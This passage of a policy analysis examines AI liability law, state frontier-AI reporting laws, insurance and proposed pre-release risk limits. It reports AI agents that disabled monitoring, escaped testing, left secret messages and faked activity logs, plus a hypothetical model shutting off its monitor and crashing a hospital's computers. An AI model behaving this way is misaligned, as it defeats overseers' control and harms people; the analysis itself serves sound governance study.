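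American law would also have to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his law review article, acknowledges that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on harm that never occurred. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make these changes. Even a legislature would face constitutional limits. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensatory damages, and in 2007 that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. The Court does let punitive damages reflect harm that the plaintiff might have suffered, but most victims of a future catastrophe would not be part of the lawsuit.

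A developer might also respond by suppressing near misses without reducing the larger danger, for instance by training a model not to deceive patients while leaving in place whatever made it deceptive. Weil agreed in an exchange with readers that this was a risk. He would award punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one.

He would also have legislatures require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer could not train or release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it. The insurer would then act much like a licensing authority. But an insurer can go bankrupt too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against the leading developers, cites a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the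 entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, a requirement to insure the full loss would amount to a ban.

The nuclear industry avoided this problem because Congress capped its liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners carry insurance and contribute to a common fund, and their liability for an accident is limited to the total, now roughly $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims receive compensation quickly but does nothing to limit the damage an accident can do. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the purpose is compensation, because it removes the financial incentive to prevent accidents whose damage would exceed it. Reactor owners still have to guard against such accidents because a safety regulator requires it.

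### Is it fair to charge a careful developer?

Critics of strict liability argue that it is unfair to make a developer pay when it has done everything possible, because nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. They note that people accused of indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule disadvantages one group, can usually try to justify the rule before being held liable. They see no reason to treat AI developers more harshly, especially when their products may benefit everyone.

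Somebody has to bear the loss. The customer who took a double dose on the chatbot's advice was no more at fault than the developer and had much less control over the risk. The developer also earns money from every conversation and can spread a $1 million loss at a tenth of a cent per conversation, whereas an injured customer would bear it alone. Strict liability can treat such losses as an operating cost without implying that the developer did wrong.

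That reply is persuasive for ordinary commercial use. It is weaker where a criminal has worked hard to defeat the safeguards, or where a university has given a model away and has no revenue to pay damages from. A compromise would be to presume negligence and let the developer disprove it. International airlines work under a version of this rule, paying for a passenger's injury regardless of fault up to about $200,000, and for anything above that unless they prove they were not negligent.

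In response to concerns about innovation, Weil argues that strict liability slows a release only when its expected harm approaches its expected benefit, which is when it should be slowed. But as the table showed, this holds only if developers collect most of the benefit.

### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 to products newly placed on the market. It expressly defines software as a product and covers AI systems. A developer is liable, even if it was not at fault, when its product is defective, meaning it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A court could find that patients are entitled to expect correct doses from a pharmacy's chatbot, in which case one wrong answer might make the chatbot defective. It could instead find that patients are not entitled to expect this, because everybody knows chatbots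 make mistakes.

The customer has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the developer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. In most countries, developers still have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence would not help much here, since developers have known for years that their models sometimes give dangerous advice.

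They may have a better argument about whether advice is a product. In 2021 the European Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column said to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also says that information is not a product. A customer would answer that the chatbot's software generated the advice, and that software now counts as a product.

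The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, and loss of property or data that they do not use solely for work, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a developer's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned it in early 2025, so claims based on fault depend on each member state's ordinary law.

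### American courts

In the United States, the pharmacy's customer would normally sue for negligence and would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer omitted. Weil says that not releasing the model doesn't count as such a precaution. He thinks a developer that follows the industry's usual practices is unlikely to lose, even if it knows they are inadequate. But courts can require more than an industry's usual practices. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found tugboat owners negligent for having no working radio receivers, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo.

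Strict liability applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting or keeping wild animals. Van der Merwe and his co-authors think frontier development might conceivably qualify, but courts seldom add to the list. Courts also usually don't apply this rule to makers of dangerous objects after the objects leave the makers' control. Shavell (2018) adds in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that only the United States requires the activity to be uncommon, which exempts common activities from the rule however dangerous they are. Only a few companies train frontier models, but more than a billion people use AI, so whether the activity counts as uncommon could depend on whether the court considers training or use.

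Product liability offers another route if a chatbot counts as a product. American courts had mostly held that software was not a product unless it came inside a physical object. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used heavily before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A chatbot's wrong answer about a dose doesn't fit clearly into either category. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict.

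State governments are instead following a consumer protection strategy that won $942 million from Meta. On 14 October 2026 eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts, in complaints that share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT builds users' trust and then reinforces their delusions, gives them dangerous medical advice and helps them plan attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits are pending.

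Consumer protection law generally lets a state act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving who was injured and how, which avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation. But a claim of deception depends on what the company told the public. OpenAI responded that "no system can be perfect". That is true, but it is a better answer to a demand for absolute safety than to the charge that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. A developer that told the public its model gives one dangerous answer in ten million would have less to fear from that charge, though the model would injure just as many people as if the developer had said nothing.

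### Bills and insurers

California has barred developers and users from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products and let both governments and injured people sue developers. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would go further by imposing strict liability for certain injuries to people other than the user.

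Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers that publish enough technical information from suits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make when using the developers' products. The state bill that OpenAI supported in 2026 would shield a developer that had published safety reports from liability for catastrophic harm, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Congress has protected industries in this way before, and Weil cites the 2005 law that shields gun manufacturers from most claims over crimes committed with their products.

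A liability shield for catastrophic harm would matter most for medium-sized disasters. A large developer could pay damages for a $5 billion disaster, so the shield would remove an incentive to prevent one. Even without the shield, damages could not fully deter a $13 trillion disaster, because no developer could pay them.

Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted wording for several kinds of policy that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. Some specialist insurers sell cover for chatbot errors. According to press reports in 2025, OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. That would pay for about eight years of injuries caused by the pharmacy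 model, but less than a third of a $1 billion disaster.

Insurers worry more about many claims at once than about a single large one. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, and fewer than one year in 500 will bring more than 20. If all the firms use the same model and a faulty update makes them fail together, the average is still ten a year, but the claims come a thousand at a time, about once a century. An insurer that sets aside money for 20 would be ruined. Exclusions also weaken the case for liability, since an uninsured firm may have nothing left to pay its victims.

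### A lawsuit to stop development

Damages come too late to prevent a release, so four campaign groups have asked a court to stop AI companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. One of the groups, Public Citizen, won the case over cosmetic dyes in 1987.

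The complaint lists attacks by AI agents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, and quotes the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs argue that the developers cannot reliably control their systems and are therefore breaking California's unfair competition law. Under that law, private groups can seek an order to stop a practice, but not damages, and they must first show that the practice has cost them money or property. California's highest court accepted in 2023 that a group can meet this condition by diverting staff and other resources to counter the practice.

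In the dye case, Congress had already prohibited any colouring that caused cancer, and the judges only had to enforce the ban. The San Francisco court has no statute that sets how much risk makes a new model unlawful. If the judge ordered a halt, the companies would ask what they had to show before they could resume. To answer, the court would need tests and limits that a claim for damages does not require.

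## What do reporting and audit duties achieve?

California, New York and Illinois require each large developer of frontier models to write, publish and follow its own safety plan, and to tell the state when something goes badly wrong. From 2028, Illinois will also require outside audits. None of the three states specifies how safe a model must be. Developers can comply with these laws today, whereas no one could comply with an absolute duty of safety, but it is less clear how much safer the laws make the models.

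### What a developer has to do

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that such a company must cover in a published framework, including how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must follow this framework. It may change the framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

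When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. About every three months, it sends a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is stealing or tampering with a model's parameters, if this leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

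New York and Illinois use much the same definition, according to KPMG's *State AI safety laws*, but they require faster reporting. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's. Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
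| Developer must follow its own framework from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report goes to | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
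| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the reporting rules from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The Illinois fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, and the California fines from the law firm O'Melveny. None of the fines is large for these companies, since a developer that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold earns $1 million in about 18 hours.

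### One incident in three states

Suppose that a large developer is using an unreleased model to maintain its own software. The model switches off the program that monitors it, reaches the internet and disables a hospital's computers. Two patients are injured because their treatment is late. The developer's staff discover this on the morning of Monday 6 March 2028.

A loss of control has caused bodily injury, so the developer must report it in all three states. The report is due by Thursday morning in New York and Illinois, and by 21 March in California. If the computers are still down and patients are in danger, the developer must tell the Illinois authorities and, in California, the police or another suitable agency within 24 hours.

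The report can be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use. New York asks for the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Neither state asks how many hours the model had run without trouble, so officials could count incidents but not calculate a rate.

Cal OES must review the report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that the office or the attorney general may then pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. But SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to make the developer shut down or fix the model. New York's office can write more detailed rules for the future. In Illinois, an auditor can check at the next annual audit whether the developer followed its framework.

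The developer may face a fine if it reported late, misdescribed what happened or ignored its own framework. Otherwise, it has broken none of the three laws, even though its model put a hospital out of action. The two patients would have to sue under ordinary liability law, because New York's act, for example, does not give injured people a right to sue under it.

If the hospital restores its computers before anyone is hurt, the developer must report the incident only if it fits the fourth category, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. If the model used an existing security gap and hid nothing, no report is due, even though the same failure might kill someone the following week.

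None of the three laws covers the case of the pharmacy customer who took a double dose. Nobody lost control of the model, and one person in hospital is far below the catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The model causes about 37 injuries a year, but even twice that many would not count, because the threshold applies to a single incident.

### Europe's wider definition

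The European Union's AI Act would probably require a report on that customer, because it counts serious harm to one person's health as a serious incident. It also counts deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk system must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 if somebody has died, and within two if it has disrupted critical infrastructure in that way. The provider must also investigate and correct the fault, and the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Those measures can include a recall, which no American state office can order under the frontier laws.

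These duties will have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. If regulators treat the pharmacy's chatbot as a medical device, its manufacturer would mostly report injuries under the separate medical device rules, which also normally allow 15 days.

Developers of the largest general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach connected with a model. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description better than it fits any in the state laws, although lawyers could dispute whether the Act covers an experimental model that nobody outside the company can use.

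### Why disclosure might make models safer

The thinking behind SB 53 comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose motto was "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put the law into practice, describe the problem it is meant to solve. If legislators act too early, they may fix the wrong rules in place, and if they wait for proof, the public may suffer serious harm in the meantime. A disclosure law lets them collect evidence first. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI.)

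Reporting duties would help partly by bringing together reports from different companies. Suppose six developers each have one case a year of an agent altering the log of its own actions. Each company could reasonably dismiss its case as a fluke. An office that received all six reports would see a case every two months on average and could warn everyone.

Published frameworks are also useful to people outside government. Hospitals and insurers can use them to compare what developers promise about their models. If a developer left out a test that its competitors describe as routine, an injured person's lawyer can cite the competitors' frameworks in a negligence case as evidence of what a reasonable firm would have done.

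The law also makes it riskier to exaggerate. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A published promise to run a particular test before release is much easier to check than a vague claim to take safety seriously.

The weakness of these duties is that the developer decides what to promise. A California Assembly analysis of the bill noted that it set no standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will spend six weeks attacking every new model, and another promises that its own staff will review safety "as appropriate". The first company breaks the law if its experts stop after five weeks, while the second complies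 with an afternoon's review. The law can therefore punish the more careful company, which gives it a reason to promise less next time.

Publicity, however, discourages a company from weakening its framework, since it has to do so publicly and give reasons. This may embarrass the company, but it doesn't prevent the change. For example, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to keep its promise to pause training.

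An audit closes only part of this gap. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as a move to independent verification, and an auditor could catch a company that skipped a test it had promised. But Latham & Watkins describe the audit as a compliance audit, so the second company's auditor would confirm that the afternoon's review took place, not judge whether it was adequate.

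### The first year of SB 53

No incident report under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, but the law exempts these reports from public records requests, so some may have been filed. From 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary that leaves out names and anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The law covers so few companies that it will be hard to say anything specific about an incident without revealing whose it was.

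The intrusions of 2026 were the first serious test of the law, and they did not trigger its reporting duty. Hugging Face was the first to tell the public that it had been attacked. On 16 July it described more than 17,000 automated actions but did not know whose agents were responsible, the broadcaster KQED reported. OpenAI came forward days later. At a hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta did not meet it either.

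That conclusion is debatable. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. The exercise was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. But Cal OES could still say the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law sets no standard for deciding this. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, because that bill counted a model acting on its own as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

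The METR and Redwood investigation also shows what a voluntary audit can leave out. OpenAI let the researchers examine 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded to the incident. Illinois's law sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so from 2028 a developer should find it harder to negotiate such limits.

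Outsiders have twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first case, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company had released the model without them (Fortune, *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law*, 2026). OpenAI replied that its framework required the safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it did not believe this one could. A company that writes its own rules can leave them ambiguous and later rely on that ambiguity, though a court need not accept its reading.

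*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's second accusation, made in September, that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control. Both complaints depended on SB 53. Without a published framework and a legal duty to follow it, the group could have accused the company of carelessness but not of breaking the law.

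California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced no fine under SB 53 by early December. He sued OpenAI in November, but the front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also says the company recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

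If that figure is right, it is the most useful number to come out of California so far, but it did not come from the reporting system. Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta says that even with a subpoena he got little more than blog posts and redacted emails (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has tested these allegations yet.

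### What crash reports revealed about automated cars

American road-safety regulators have more experience with mandatory reports. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Initially, they had to report serious crashes within one day. A year later NHTSA published data on 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 of which involved Teslas.

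Tesla's count was high partly because it had far more such cars on the road than most of its competitors. Its cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often heard of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned people not to use these counts to compare manufacturers. Counts of AI incidents would have the same problem, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will discover more incidents than one that doesn't. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report any.

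The counts became much more informative when Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published the distance its cars had travelled. Its researchers calculated that in 56.7 million miles of driving, the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders could check the crashes against the government's list. None of the three state laws requires AI developers to report the equivalent figure from their usage logs.

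The reports also led NHTSA to open an investigation into 2.4 million Teslas in October 2024, after the company reported four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The crashes would have meant little to a local police force, but the agency could see what they had in common and could order a recall if it found a defect.

The clearest case of a punished false report involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. It later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000, which are about the size of the fines in the AI laws. California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars three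 weeks after the accident, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. Losing the permit mattered far more than the fines, but frontier AI developers don't have a permit that a regulator could suspend.

Crash reporting missed dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused a crash. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. No child had been hit, so Waymo had no crash to report, and NHTSA learned of the problem from a video in the news. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 cases in footage from its buses' cameras. Waymo then recalled its software.

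### Near misses in aviation

Aviation has a system for reporting near misses because of an accident in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia and killed all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to land and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and barely cleared the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

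The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting such reports from pilots the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting them in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the reports, because regulators ordered ground-proximity alarms at about the same time and many other improvements followed.

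Pooling reports of near misses should work for AI too, because developers train their models in similar ways and are likely to run into similar faults. But SB 53 doesn't offer companies the bargain that pilots get. It protects employees who report a serious danger, but a company that promptly reports an incident can still be fined or sued over it, so it has a reason to read the definition of an incident narrowly. A waiver for near misses would probably bring in many more reports. It would also forgive some careless companies, which the public may find harder to accept than forgiving a pilot.

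A regulator can have the information it needs and still wait, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. After the first crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a repair, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first. The FAA could have grounded the fleet at any time, but an AI office that received an equally alarming report under the state laws would have no such power.

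### Why developers accept these duties

SB 53 requires large developers to do much of what they were already doing. The legislature found in the law that the major companies had voluntarily made publishing frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently. A company that complies still decides when to release its products and how much risk to accept. A ban on unsafe release, such as the one New York deleted, would let a court disagree with the company about whether a product worth billions is safe to release.

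Similar laws in several states are also easier to comply with than different ones. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53. Another California Assembly analysis, from July 2025, describes a version that required annual independent audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not require them. The duties that companies now support are partly those that remained after they negotiated the rest out of the bill.

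Their support is still fairly good evidence that the duties are workable, whereas critics of SB 1047 called that bill unworkable. Whether the duties are also weak depends on the duty. The incident-reporting rule has been weak so far, since it did not cover the most serious known failures of 2026. The duty on companies to follow their own frameworks is stronger than it looks because it makes their specific promises enforceable, but an attorney general has to be willing to bring a case. Audits could be stronger still if auditors get the access that METR and Redwood did not get.

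The incident rule would be the easiest to fix. A legislature could make developers report every time a model enters an outside system without permission, even if it happens in a test or no one is hurt. Developers could also have to report the hours their agents ran. Officials would then have heard from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and perhaps about the earlier escapes, but they would still have needed a separate power to stop the tests.

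## Could the law set a risk limit to be met before release?

The law could set a risk limit and bar developers from releasing a model until they have shown that it stays within that limit. This is the closest workable alternative to an absolute duty of safety, though some failures would remain lawful, as they do for aircraft. Officials with the power to stop a test or a release would then know in advance when to use it. The limit could be a probability, a list of forbidden behaviours, or a standard that a regulator applies to the developer's whole argument for safety.

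### A number for the worst case

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), a press interview, Russell argues that if a one in ten million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, then the acceptable chance of human extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. He concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The New World reports that he gave a much higher figure, a factor of ten million.

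The difference may be due to units. The interview lists AI company heads' estimates of the chance that AI does catastrophic harm to humanity, which range from 10 to 25 per cent. These appear to be chances that it ever happens, whereas Russell's limit of one in 100 million is per year. Ten per cent is ten million times that limit. Spread evenly over a century, it is about one in a thousand per year, which is 100,000 times the limit, or a million times the stricter one. A statute would have to specify the period, because that choice changes the result a hundredfold.

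The nuclear comparison is also imprecise. The New World gives the accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million, but the American regulator's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Russell's limit can still be defended without this comparison. With eight billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance each year of killing everyone amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, which governments tolerate from many industries, while a one in a thousand chance amounts to eight million.

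Russell would allow more risk for lesser harms. Madhyamam Online's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation* reports that in February 2026 he urged policymakers to define acceptable levels of risk for different consequences. Dutch planners long used a guideline of this kind for chemical plants. It allowed an accident that killed ten people at most once in 100,000 years at any one site, and one that killed 100 at most once in ten million years, so an accident with ten times the deaths had to be a hundred times rarer.

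Stellar Moments gives Russell's example of a milder harm, an AI system impersonating a human, which might be acceptable once a month. The model in the pharmacy example has three billion conversations a month, so it could fail only once in three billion. By the rule of three, its developer would need nine billion trials without a failure to show that it meets this limit. A start-up with 3,000 conversations a month could fail once in 3,000. A monthly limit therefore becomes stricter as a service grows, whereas a limit per conversation allows more failures in total.

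A limit for humanity as a whole also has to be divided among the models in use. If fifty frontier models shared a yearly limit of one in 100 million equally, each could carry a yearly risk of only one in five billion.

### Red lines

A legislature could avoid probabilities by naming things that must never happen. In 2023 Russell argued that governments had to keep unsafe systems from causing havoc, and complained that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems", as Fortune (2023) reported. In September 2025 a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments at the United Nations General Assembly to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable limits to what AI may do and what people may use it for.

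The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes an attempt by experts to define red lines for AI. The society, a non-profit that helped to launch the campaign, brought together 76 people from 16 countries in London that December, at a meeting called the Athens Roundtable. They came from governments, universities, campaign groups and AI companies, and discussed red lines in seven areas, from weapons of mass destruction to criminal justice. The proposals drew notable support but not full consensus.

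Several of the proposals would bar AI systems from launching a nuclear weapon by themselves, deciding a criminal sentence or controlling a power grid directly. These bans can be absolute, because a government can comply fully by leaving the system unconnected, and an inspector can check the connections. The participants noticed that the bans still leave a loophole, because a human may approve whatever the system recommends without reading it.

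A ban on a capability is harder to enforce. One proposal would bar the release of systems with "superhuman persuasion". A suggested test is an uplift study, which compares what people achieve alone, what they achieve with the model's help, and what the model achieves alone. Someone would still have to decide how persuasive a system may be. A study could also miss a dangerous ability, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

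Bans on what a model may say or do leave some residual risk. The participants wanted a strict prohibition on answers that help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but the same report accepts that no guardrail can stop every jailbreak. A model with the relevant knowledge will therefore occasionally give such answers. The regulator must either keep the model off the market or replace the strict prohibition with a numerical limit on how often it may give them.

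Russell wants developers to prove compliance with red lines before release. Many participants in London feared that the lines would be purely symbolic unless someone could technically verify compliance. They also worried that a limit on AI systems improving other AI systems would be arbitrary, since the process is gradual and has already begun. This objection is weaker because an arbitrary limit can still be enforceable. Driving slightly above a speed limit is only slightly more dangerous than driving at it, but police can enforce the limit because it is a number and they have an instrument that measures speed.

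### Fixing the failure rate before the test

Levy and Perl make the same comparison with speed limits, and their April 2026 paper proposes a method that could serve as the instrument. The method has two stages, which separate deciding how much risk is acceptable from measuring the risk.

In the first stage, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of conditions in which the system has to work, such as the amount of glare that a car's camera must handle. Engineering cannot determine δ, which depends on how much harm people will accept in return for the benefits. The authority publishes both figures with its reasons, so that the people affected can contest them and a developer cannot pick a convenient limit after seeing its results.

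The second stage uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. They work on a neural network that sorts inputs into categories and gives each category a score. The test runs as follows:

1. The tester takes an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian.
2. Software generates many random variations of the photograph within ε.
3. For each variation, the tester records the highest score that the network gives to a wrong answer.
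4. A statistical check shows whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they don't, a mathematical transformation may bring them into that shape.
5. From the curve, the tester calculates how often a wrong score would be high enough to cause an error.
6. The tester repeats this for a random sample of photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The network passes if the average plus the margin is no higher than δ. The tester needs only the inputs and the scores, so a developer can keep the model's parameters secret. An outside body can also repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, which would help the pharmacy chain whose supplier replaced the model between March and April.

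Assuming a bell curve greatly reduces the number of tests the fifth step needs. Suppose the wrong scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and an error occurs when a score exceeds 0.50. That threshold is five standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve the chance of exceeding it is about one in 3.5 million. A tester could get this figure from 1,000 variations, whereas 1,000 trials without an error would show, by the rule of three, only that the rate is below three in a thousand. The extra precision comes from the assumed shape of the curve. A sample of 1,000 seldom contains scores much beyond three standard deviations, so it gives little evidence about how common scores are at five. If extreme scores are somewhat more common than a bell curve implies, the true failure rate could be hundreds of times higher without the check detecting it.

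### The braking example

Levy and Perl apply the method to a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among the causes of failure. The three causes in their example are glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. If cause *i* is present for a share ω*ᵢ* of the time, and the system then fails with probability *Pᵢ*, ω₁*P*₁ + ω₂*P*₂ + ω₃*P*₃ must not exceed the limit, δ.

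For example, suppose δ is one in a million, and glare is present 5 per cent of the time, scratches 1 per cent and noise always. The regulator could divide the budget by allowing four failures per million under glare, 30 per million with a scratched lens and 0.5 per million from noise. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, these add up to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5, or one per million. If the system fails the test only under glare, the developer knows to work on that weakness.

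Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept and report no measurements from a real car. Compliance with their limit would be extremely hard to demonstrate. The margin in the sixth step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which a tester needs about ln(100) ÷ 2*t*² photographs for a margin *t* at 99 per cent confidence. A margin of one in a thousand requires 2.3 million photographs, which is feasible. A margin of one in a billion requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million photographs per second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative and say that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they give no figure. Other formulas require fewer photographs, but still more than four billion without further assumptions.

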